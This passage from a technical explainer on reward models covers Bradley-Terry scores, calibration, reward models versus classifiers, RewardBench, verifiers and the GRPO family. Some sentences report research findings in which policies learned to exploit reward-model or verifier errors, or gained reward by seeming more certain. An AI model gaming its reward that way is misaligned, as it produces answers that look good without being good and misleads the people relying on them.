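They then trained two language models, one with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and one with a variant called CDPO, and compared how well each predicted prices for pairs outside the training data. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its implied score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. CDPO fits the gaps between these implied scores to the stated prices, and its mean squared error was 55.92 percent lower than DPO's.

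This shows that the prices contain learnable information that ordinary comparisons didn't supply. It doesn't show that prices measure importance correctly, since CDPO was trained on prices and DPO was not. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the noise in each choice is logistic, but differences in quality across a dataset can have any distribution. Whitfill and Slocum's other objection, that the prices are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, is therefore not evidence against the model.

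### Did prices improve the trained models?

In the most direct test, labellers judged three prompts and then said which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. CDPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3 percent of the 401 trials, and DPO did so in 83.3 percent. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO did so in 91.7 percent and DPO in 33.3 percent.

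A second experiment treated an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. DPO was given only the order of each pair, while CDPO was given the exact gap. The policy trained with CDPO got about 50 percent more reward. Human labellers can't supply exact gaps, so this result shows how much perfect information about the strength of preferences would help.

The third experiment used the real prices:

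| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, because CDPO does better where more is at stake and worse on style. But most of these accuracies are close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and the paper gives no error margins for them. The results also vary a lot with β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference policy. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65 percent of pairs correctly and DPO 50 percent. At 0.25, both ranked only 34 percent correctly.

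Money has an advantage as a unit because five dollars is five times as much as one dollar whatever the prompt. But it measures value on the same scale only if an extra dollar matters equally at every price. The labellers also stated prices without paying them, though Whitfill and Slocum reply that experimental economists have often found no major difference between stated and actual payments. Even a labeller who names an honest price for a medical answer may misjudge what it is worth to the patient.

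The researchers also divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation. This stops a rich labeller from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much labellers care overall. Agreement between labellers was about 67 percent on a small test set. Stated prices are probably a better guide to importance than choice rates, but this evidence doesn't show that a price of 4 means twice the improvement of a price of 2.

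### Do 88 percent really choose the higher-scored response?

A gap may accurately predict how often annotators choose the higher-scored response, even if it indicates little about how important the difference is. A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs where it gives the higher-scored response an 88 percent chance of being chosen, annotators choose that response 88 percent of the time. This check needs only one label per pair because it pools many pairs with similar predictions.

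*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models, uses the expected calibration error to measure the mismatch. This method sorts the predictions into bins and averages the differences between the predicted and actual rates, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. Suppose one bin has 600 pairs, with a predicted rate of 73 percent and an actual rate of 70, and another has 400 pairs, with a predicted rate of 88 percent and an actual rate of 80. The error is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8, or 5 percentage points.

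How often people agree gives a rough idea of how large the gaps should be. *InfAlign* (2024) cites earlier work in which human raters often agreed on fewer than 77 percent of pairs in common preference tasks. If the same share of people preferred the more popular response in every pair, 77 percent agreement would put that share at about 87 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 1.9. Real pairs vary, but a reward model that gives most pairs in such data a gap of 5 is overconfident.

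In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements were slightly underconfident, meaning that annotators chose the higher-scored response more often than the models predicted.

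In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on a popular benchmark and found that calibration correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy. A reward model can therefore rank pairs well and still give gaps of the wrong size. *RewardUQ* compared methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the size and prior training of the underlying language model mattered most.

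Good calibration on average can also hide errors that cancel out. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecast 30 percent chance of rain that is right on average but too high in one season and too low in another. Similarly, a reward model might predict 88 percent for both sums and poems when the real rates are 98 percent for sums and 78 percent for poems.

Calibration may also fail on new kinds of text. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes that when language models stand in for human annotators, calibration on one set of comparisons doesn't guarantee calibration on another. Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on text written by language models, then tested them on comparisons written by people. In one comparison, the reward models strongly preferred a confident but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to an honest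 "I don't know".

Reinforcement learning creates this kind of shift, because the policy's responses change as it learns. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. At first, both reward models gave the policy's responses similar scores. Later, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit that reward model's errors. A gap of 2 that meant an 88 percent chance of the higher-scoring response being preferred at the start of training may mean a quite different chance by the end.

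## How does a reward model differ from a good/bad classifier?

Developers train a classifier on pointwise labels, which are judgements of one response at a time, such as "good" or "bad". The network can be the same as a reward model's, with the same linear layer producing one number, s. The classifier's probability that the response is good is σ(s), so s is the log-odds of "good". The loss for one response is

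−log σ(s) if the label is "good"
−log(1 − σ(s)) if the label is "bad"

A classifier's loss on each response depends only on that response's score, so a constant added to all the scores doesn't cancel out. Suppose a classifier gives a good response a score of 2 and a bad response −2, for a loss of 0.127 on each. Adding 10 to both scores brings the good response's loss close to zero but raises the bad one's to 8. Good/bad labels therefore determine the overall level of the scores, which preference pairs don't.

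| | Reward model trained on pairs | Good/bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two responses to one prompt, with the preferred one marked | One response, with a label |
| Loss | −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) | −log σ(s) or −log(1 − σ(s)) |
| What the output estimates | Through gaps, how often annotators prefer one response to another | The probability that a response is good |
| Meaning of zero | None | "Good" and "bad" are equally likely |
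| All candidates are bad | One of them still ranks first | All get low probabilities |
| All candidates are good | The best still ranks first | All get high probabilities, with little to separate them |

### Sydney and Paris

Suppose a developer has one model of each kind and asks a policy for the capitals of Australia and France. The policy gives three answers to each question. All three answers about Australia are wrong (the capital is Canberra), and all three about France are right. The two models might score them like this:

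| Response | Reward model's score | Classifier's probability of "correct" | Classifier's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 4% | −3.2 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2% | −3.9 |
| Vienna | −2 | 1% | −4.6 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 2 | 98% | 3.9 |
| Paris. | 1 | 98% | 3.9 |
| paris | −2 | 97% | 3.5 |

With best-of-n, the reward model selects "Sydney" for the first question and the full sentence about Paris for the second. Both score 2 and beat the runner-up by 1 point, so the developer can't tell from the scores that "Sydney" is only the best of a set of bad answers. The classifier also ranks "Sydney" first but gives it only a 4 percent probability of being good, so the developer can withhold the answer or ask the policy for more candidates. The reward model is more useful for the question about France, where it separates a tidy answer from a careless one and the classifier barely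 distinguishes them.

A real reward model might well score "Sydney" lower than "Paris", because it may have learned to give lower scores to errors it detects. However, the prompt offset can hide this difference.

When prompts are hard, it is common for every response in a set to be bad. If each response has a 5 percent chance of being correct, four responses will all be wrong 81 percent of the time, and sixteen will all be wrong 44 percent of the time. Best-of-n returns an answer even when all of them are wrong. An outside option, discussed later with the other repairs, would let a reward model reject the whole set.

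### Why people call reward models classifiers

The Bradley-Terry loss trains a classifier of pairs of responses rather than single responses. Its two classes are "response 1 preferred" and "response 2 preferred", and the first response's score minus the second's is the log-odds that response 1 is preferred. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses "classifier" in this sense when it describes reward model training as training a classifier to predict which of two answers a person will prefer.

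Comparing two responses is different from classifying a single response as good or bad, but descriptions of reward models can blur the two. The same paper says that a good reward model "stably assigns credit to the classes of good or bad content". Lambert also wrote of a loss "classifying between two classes, good and bad" in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post on his newsletter, Interconnects. In that post, he ran a public reward model on the opening words of a sentence, and "I love to walk" scored −0.385 while "I love to walk the" scored 0.176. Adding "the" did not turn a bad text into a good one, so the sign of the score does not separate good from bad.

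RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy. In each pair, the chosen response is better than the rejected one for a checkable reason, and the reward model has to give it the higher score. A model passes if it gives the chosen response 7 and the rejected one 5, or −3 and −4. The paper reports results for more than 80 models, and the best open one had an overall score of 89.0. That score measures how well the model ranked pairs, not how often it could tell whether a response was good.

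The four scores at the start of this report illustrate the difference. Suppose annotators preferred the answer that scored 7 to the one that scored 5, and the poem that scored 1 to the one that scored −1. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100 percent. But if the developer labels the preferred responses "good" and the others "bad", no single cutoff classifies more than three of the four correctly. A cutoff of 0 wrongly classifies the answer that scored 5 as good, and a cutoff of 6 wrongly classifies the poem that scored 1 as bad.

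RewardBench builds some of its pairs from pointwise labels. One subset pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1, and a harder one pairs answers rated 7 or 8 with answers rated 5 or 6. Other subsets pair correct code with buggy code. The benchmark uses these labels only to decide which response should score higher.

### Naming a colour of the rainbow

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first RewardBench, and models scored about 20 points lower on it on average. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to give the correct one the highest score. A model that scored at random would succeed 25 percent of the time. The leading model averaged 84.1 over six subjects, but scored 66.3 on following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

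The "Ties" subset, with 102 prompts, comes closer to testing for good and bad classes. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers and unlimited wrong ones. To pass the accuracy part, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. The other part tests whether the score margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers.

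Suppose "red" scores 5, "green" 4.5 and "violet" 4, while the best wrong answer, "pink", scores 2. The reward model passes both parts because the right answers span 1 point and the lowest of them is 2 points above "pink". If "pink" scored 3.5, the order would still be correct, but the model would fail the second part because the margin of half a point would be smaller than the spread. Malik and colleagues want the margin to exceed the spread so that reinforcement learning pushes the policy more strongly towards correct answers in general than towards one particular correct answer.

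A reward model that passes has sorted the answers to that prompt into two bands. The bands can still sit at any score level, because the prompt offset isn't fixed. The benchmark also can't show whether a reward model would identify a set with no right answer, because every prompt has at least one right answer.

Researchers still use the benchmark in 2026, though not always in full. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a best-of-4 test over all six subjects, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting. Without Ties, only the order of the scores matters. *Diffusion Reward Models* also uses PPE Correctness, a benchmark that labels the correctness of 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts. These labels make it possible to measure how often the top-scored response is correct, which depends on both the policy's responses and the reward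 model.

A reward model that ranks responses well also tends to do well in uses that need only ranking. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the reward models' benchmark scores and results on other tasks. Benchmark scores were less reliable predictors of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all raised the policy's average to around 60. Three with scores from 69 to 73, built on a different language model from the policy's, raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

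### A classifier's zero is relative too

When a classifier gives a response log-odds of zero, the labels "good" and "bad" are equally likely, but which responses get a zero depends on who labelled the data and which responses they saw. A strict labeller calls fewer responses good than a lenient one. If the probability of a "good" label is σ(quality − standard), raising the standard by 2 lowers every response's log-odds by 2. The ranking stays the same, but responses with log-odds between 0 and 2 drop below zero.

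The share of good responses in the training data also matters. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of "good" = log(P(text | good) / P(text | bad)) + log(share good / share bad)

A certain kind of response might be nine times as common among good responses as among bad ones. If half the training responses were good, the second term is zero and the classifier gives such a response log-odds of 2.2, or a 90 percent chance of being good. If only a tenth were good, the second term is −2.2 and the same response gets log-odds of zero, or 50 percent. A developer who knows both shares can correct for the difference by adding a constant to the log-odds, provided that good responses and bad responses each look the same in both cases.

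A developer can use the classifier's log-odds to rank responses, as in best-of-n. But the labels don't record which of two good responses is better. A plain poem that nearly everyone finds acceptable may get a 99 percent probability of being good, and a brilliant but odd one 80 percent. The classifier then ranks the plain poem higher, even if most readers who compared the two would choose the odd one.

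Disagreement among labellers can supply some of the missing ranking information, much as it reveals gaps between the responses in preference pairs. If labellers apply different standards, an excellent response will meet more of them than a mediocre one. This stops working once nearly every labeller passes both. Finer ratings help less than one might expect, at least when a language model gives them. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate responses separately from 1 to 10, the models tended to give several responses to the same prompt the same rating.

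### Ranked and binary tasks in 2021

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) includes an early comparison of ranking and classification. It compares each with imitation learning, which trains a language model only to reproduce the good examples, using language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The three ranked tasks were choosing the better of two summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a description, and judging which of two situations is more pleasant. The six binary tasks, which had right and wrong answers, were writing correct Python functions, predicting a missing word at the end of a passage, and making four kinds of ethical judgement, such as whether an action is morally acceptable.

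Training on preferences worked much better than imitation on the ranked tasks and about as well on the binary ones. For the Python task, which was binary, the researchers took about 500,000 functions from public code, had language models write new versions, and tested which ones worked. They trained one model to score working versions above broken ones and another to imitate the working versions. The two models were about equally good at picking out a working function from up to 100 new attempts.

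Askell and colleagues find the pattern fairly intuitive. A model that learns a ranked task by imitation must copy either only the very best examples, which are few, or many mediocre ones. On a binary task, every correct example is worth copying. They add that their code models had already been trained on a lot of Python, which made imitation unusually strong.

The researchers used the pairwise loss for both kinds of task, so the experiment doesn't show that a ranking loss beats a classification loss. They say that for correctness it would be better to predict whether each example is correct.

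The pairwise loss can, however, train a true classifier if each pair consists of the same text with two different labels. For data with labels such as "good" and "bad", the researchers added the right label to the end of one copy of the text and the wrong label to the end of the other. Any constant that belongs to the text cancels out, so the gap between the two scores is the log-odds of the label. A gap of zero means that both labels are equally likely.

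Askell and colleagues used the same method on ranked data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. If response A was better than response B, they trained the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B". After further training on a new task, models that started with this training outperformed models that started with ordinary ranking by an average of about 5 percentage points with 500 new pairs, and about 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a detailed ranking learned from one source has to be unlearned when the next task ranks texts differently, and a small experiment with artificial data seemed to confirm this. "Good" in these pairs meant only "better than the other response", so the labels didn't show whether either response was acceptable.

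### Winners and losers

Three years later, Sun and colleagues compared the two losses. They split each preference pair into two examples, labelled the preferred response "won" and the other "lost", and trained an ordinary classifier on single responses. They used the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

The researchers ran over 12,000 experiments with six language models, two datasets, and different amounts and qualities of labels. They simulated the annotators, using an existing reward model's score as the "true" score of each response and adding labeling errors that became rarer as the gap between two responses' scores grew. Each new reward model then selected its highest-scoring response out of 500 for each test prompt, and the researchers measured how much the true score improved.

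The classifiers usually outperformed the Bradley-Terry model. They did so with 5,000 to 40,000 labelled pairs, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The simulated errors followed the logistic form that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so a mismatched noise model doesn't explain the classifiers' advantage. It is unclear how far the result applies to human annotators, whose errors may follow other patterns. Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, the experiments don't show which method gives better gaps between scores.

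The won/lost classifier does have a definite zero, but it marks an even chance of winning against the opponents in the training data. Suppose annotators compare the three wrong answers about Australia, and their choices follow the reward model's scores of 2, 1 and −2. If each answer meets the other two equally often, the classifier learns the following:

| Response | Chance of winning | Log-odds |
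|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 86% | 1.8 |
| Melbourne | 61% | 0.5 |
| Vienna | 3% | −3.4 |

Two wrong answers end up above zero. The three correct answers about Paris would get the same numbers, because the gaps between their scores are the same. Every comparison produces one winner and one loser, so half the labels for each prompt are "won", however good or bad the responses are.

Adding a better answer to the comparisons lowers an answer's chance of winning and its log-odds. If the comparisons also included "Canberra", with a score of 6, the chance of "Sydney" winning would fall to 58 percent and its log-odds to 0.3. To find out whether an answer is acceptable, developers need labels assigned to it without comparing it to other answers.

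### Verifiers and automatic checks

Such labels are easy to produce for maths problems, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used these labels to train a verifier, a classifier that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They first trained a language model on 7,500 school maths problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right answer.

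The verifier was trained with squared error rather than the logarithmic loss, on labels of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Average squared error is also smallest when the score p equals the true probability that a solution is correct. If 30 percent of the solutions that the verifier scores the same are correct, their average loss is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at p = 0.3. Switching to the logarithmic loss made a negligible difference.

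For each test problem, the policy generated 100 solutions and the verifier selected the one it rated most likely to be correct. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. But the procedure returned the top-rated solution even if its probability of being correct was low. A classifier helps developers avoid accepting the least bad of several bad solutions only if they also check how high the top score is.

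The verifier's output also reflected its training data. In one example, its confidence was low at the start of a correct solution and rose as the solution went on. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the large share of incorrect solutions in training, which is the effect of the prior term in Bayes' rule. A solution was labeled correct if it reached the right number, even if its reasoning was flawed and it got there by luck.

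Developers can often use a pass/fail check as the reward instead of a trained classifier. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists several such checks. One requires the answer to match the reference text exactly, and another tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. A third gives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer to another language model, which outputs yes or no. For code, a program runs the response and passes it only if it succeeds on every test. Each check passes or fails a response without comparing it to others.

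### What happens after a response passes

Pass/fail rewards and reward model scores give the policy different incentives. Suppose a policy writes four programs for the same task:

| Program | Tests as reward | Classifier's probability of "correct" | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing useful | 0 | 1% | −3 |
| Nearly works | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Works, but is hard to read | 1 | 96% | 2 |
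| Works and is easy to read | 1 | 97% | 4 |

If the tests are the reward, the policy gains nothing by making a working program easier to read. It gains almost nothing from the classifier's probability, which is already near its maximum. The reward model adds another 2 points for readability, and would add more for any further change that annotators tend to like. This is useful when the change is a real improvement, but the score also rises when the change only exploits an error in the reward model.

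The incentive also depends on whether the developer uses the classifier's probability or its log-odds as the reward. Going from 95 to 99 percent adds 0.04 to the probability but 1.65 to the log-odds. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a policy trained on them can keep gaining reward by making its responses look more certain to pass.

Pass/fail rewards give a weak policy little to learn from. If the policy solves a task once in a thousand attempts, all sixteen attempts in a batch will fail 98 percent of the time, and the tests won't show which came closest. A reward model will still rank the failed attempts, which gives the policy a training signal. The same ranking can mislead a user who wants a correct answer, because the top response may only be the least bad one.

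A policy can exploit a trained classifier's mistakes even when the reward has a ceiling. When Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to pick from more and more solutions, the results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

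## Does the arbitrary level of the scores affect reinforcement learning?

A prompt offset doesn't change which policy is best, as long as every response receives exactly one score. An offset of 10 on prompt B raises every policy's average score on that prompt by 10 and doesn't affect the KL penalty, so the order of the policies stays the same. Offsets can still make training slow and erratic, because developers estimate average scores from a limited number of responses.

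### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference policy. Training maximises the average score minus the penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Both sums run over all possible responses. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), they combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

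The quantities π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) are all positive but don't add up to 1. Calling their total Z and dividing by it gives a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The policy can't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

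Adding C(x) to every score multiplies each e^(r(y)/β) by e^(C(x)/β). It also multiplies Z by that factor, so the factor cancels. Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy writes each of the two poems half the time. Scores of 1 and −1 give weights of 2.718 and 0.368, so the best policy writes the first poem 88 percent of the time. Scores of 11 and 9 give weights of 59,874 and 8,103, and the best policy still writes the first poem 88 percent of the time.

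### Using a policy as a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula around to get the score from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is a prompt offset, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. This is why DPO can fit a policy directly to preference pairs. Without the cancellation, developers would have to calculate Z(x), a sum over every possible response.

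Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of the form β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), so DPO doesn't restrict which preferences a policy can represent.

In each class, DPO picks the reward for which Z(x) is 1. In the example of the two poems, this gives scores of 0.57 and −1.43, whether the original scores were 1 and −1 or 11 and 9. These implied scores have a fixed zero, but a score of zero means only that the policy gives the response the same probability as the reference policy does, so a bad poem can score above zero if the reference policy usually writes worse ones.

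### Four scores and one baseline

In practice, developers can't sum over all possible responses, so a basic reinforcement learning algorithm samples a few. It subtracts a baseline from each score to get the advantage, then changes the network's weights to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect on the weights.

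Suppose the developer puts the four responses from prompts A and B in one batch and uses the batch's average score, 3, as the baseline:

| Response | Score | Advantage with the batch mean | Advantage with the prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer to the sum | 7 | +4 | +1 |
| Worse answer to the sum | 5 | +2 | −1 |
| Better poem | 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Worse poem | −1 | −4 | −1 |

With the batch mean, this training step makes the worse answer to the sum more likely and the better poem less likely. The better poem loses less probability than the worse one, but if the policy can write thousands of other poems, most of the lost probability goes to poems that the reward model hasn't scored in this step.

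These errors cancel over many steps if the algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns from responses sampled from the current policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the standard proof. Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the network's weights. The average push from a constant b in the advantage is

Σ π(y) × b × ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

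because the probabilities always add up to 1. When the policy writes other poems in later steps, the same constant pushes those down too, and on average no poem gains or loses from it.

The cost is extra variance. Take a policy that writes only the two poems, each half the time, and let training adjust the log-odds of writing the better one. Each sampled response pushes these log-odds by half its advantage, upwards for the better poem and downwards for the worse one:

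| Advantages | Push after sampling the better poem | Push after sampling the worse poem | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 (prompt mean as baseline) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| −2 and −4 (batch mean as baseline) | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| +11 and +9 (offset of 10, no baseline) | +5.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 | 5 |

To estimate the average push with a standard error of 0.1, the developer would need 225 samples in the second case and 2,500 in the third. Rafailov and colleagues likewise note that the normalising term doesn't affect the best policy, but that leaving it out can cause high variance and unstable learning.

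### When the errors don't cancel

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, often makes several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated them. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the response's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. (Real implementations apply this ratio token by token.) With this correction alone, a constant offset would still cancel on average.

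However, PPO also clips the ratio to stop the policy from moving too far. With a typical limit of 0.2, a response with a positive advantage stops having an effect once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. An offset can change the sign of the advantage, and therefore which limit applies.

Suppose the two poems began at 50 percent each, and a few updates have moved the better one to 65 percent and the worse one to 35, so their ratios are 1.3 and 0.7. With advantages of +1 and −1, both poems have passed their limits and the batch has no further effect. With +4 and +2, only the better poem has passed its limit, so the next update makes the worse poem more probable. With −2 and −4, only the worse poem has passed its limit, so the next update makes the better poem less probable. Clipping only matters for responses whose probabilities have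 already changed a lot, so smaller updates reduce this error.

PPO usually gets its baseline from a value model, a network that predicts the final score from the prompt and the text so far. An error in this prediction also cancels on average if the algorithm only subtracts the prediction from the final score. But PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which also uses predictions made later in the text. These later predictions depend on the tokens the policy has just chosen, so errors in them may not cancel.

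An offset in the scores can affect training if the value model has not learned it. Suppose the offset is 10 and the value model predicts zero everywhere. GAE shrinks the effect of the final score by a factor λ for each token between a choice and the end of the text. At λ = 0.95, a choice made 10 tokens before the end receives 6.0 points of the offset, and one made 50 tokens before the end receives 0.8. Choices that end the response sooner therefore receive more credit, or less if the offset is −10. In this case, the arbitrary level of the scores affects the length of the policy's responses.

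### Ways to remove the offset

Developers can subtract a fixed number from all scores before reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT paper chose this number so that human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero. The subtraction removes a level shared by all prompts but leaves the differences between prompts. Subtracting 3 from the four scores gives 4, 2, −2 and −4, the same result as subtracting the batch mean.

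A separate baseline for each prompt removes those differences. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier projects that used the score of a human-written response to the same prompt as the baseline. If a human's poem scored 0.5, the policy's two poems would get advantages of 0.5 and −1.5, whatever the prompt offset. A single human response is a noisy baseline, though, because an unusually good or bad one shifts all the advantages for that prompt.

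A well-trained value model also learns the level of each prompt's scores, but it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token, while the value model must predict accurately at every token.

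*DeepSeekMath* therefore introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and GRPO calculates

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the group's mean score exactly removes any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. The report says this suits reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In the report's training run, the policy generated 64 responses to each question and was updated once after each round of sampling, so the probability ratios between the new and old policies were all 1 and clipping had no effect. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, but this gain came from the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much subtracting the mean contributed.

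The group mean includes the score of the response being judged, which brings the advantage closer to zero. With scores of 7 and 5, subtracting the group mean gives advantages of +1 and −1. The leave-one-out method subtracts the mean score of the other responses instead, which gives +2 and −2. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leave-one-out advantages always equal the group-mean advantages multiplied by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of responses in the group. The choice of method therefore makes little difference in a large group.

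### What happens when GRPO divides by the standard deviation

Subtracting the mean already removes the prompt offset. Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 7 and 5 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 7 and 6.99 have a standard deviation of 0.005, and their advantages are also +1 and −1. The reward model predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring response 88 percent of the time in the first case and 50.2 percent in the second, but GRPO reinforces that response equally strongly in both.

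Some versions add a small constant to the standard deviation to keep the calculation stable, as *AgentMath* (2025) does. A constant of 0.0001 would reduce the advantages for scores of 7 and 6.99 only to +0.98 and −0.98. It would make a real difference only for much smaller gaps.

The division also weakens the KL penalty on prompts where scores barely differ. If the standard deviation stayed fixed, dividing the scores by it would give the same best policy as multiplying β by it instead. At a standard deviation of 0.005, the penalty is in effect 200 times weaker, so the policy can move far from the reference for a trivial improvement in score.

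Liu and colleagues criticised the division in the case where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If a share p of the answers in a group is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half are correct. The division therefore gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. With eight answers, the advantages are:

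| Correct answers in the group | GRPO: correct and incorrect | Without division: correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.88 and −0.13 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 and −1.00 | +0.50 and −0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.13 and −0.88 |

GRPO multiplies the advantages by 3.0 in the first and last rows and by 2.0 in the middle row. Liu and colleagues point out that other reinforcement learning algorithms often divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. That changes the size of the update but scales the advantages for every question by the same factor.

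*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p. An improvement from 1 to 2 percent then counts about four times as much as one from 50 to 51 percent. A policy that solves every problem is best under both measures, but if a policy can't solve them all, the division may affect which ones it does well on.

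In small groups, right-or-wrong rewards limit the inflation, because a group of eight with mixed results can't have a standard deviation below 0.33. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that in groups of this size, the division multiplied advantages by an average of 2.84 for prompts in its hardest category and 2.43 for easy prompts, a difference of 17 percent. The categories differed more in how often their prompts contributed to training. A group had no effect if all eight answers were correct or all were wrong, and the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Reward model scores have no such limit because they can be arbitrarily close together, so the inflation can be much worse than in these experiments.

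Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also doesn't divide by the length of each response, which in GRPO had made the penalty per token smaller for long incorrect answers. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter incorrect answers than GRPO and did about as well on the benchmarks. These results are weak evidence about the division by the standard deviation, because they removed both divisions together and the change in length is what one would expect from removing the length division.

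### GRPO in 2026

Developers have not settled on one version of GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists Dr. GRPO and leave-one-out among the fixes for GRPO. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, still divides by the standard deviation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports using GRPO for a released model that works in English and eight Indian languages.

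*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to express their uncertainty accurately, tests the division directly. Removing it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's results by 0.06 on average across tasks, so the later experiments omitted it. This test is more relevant than the comparison by Liu and colleagues because it changed only the division, but it covers one model and one kind of task.

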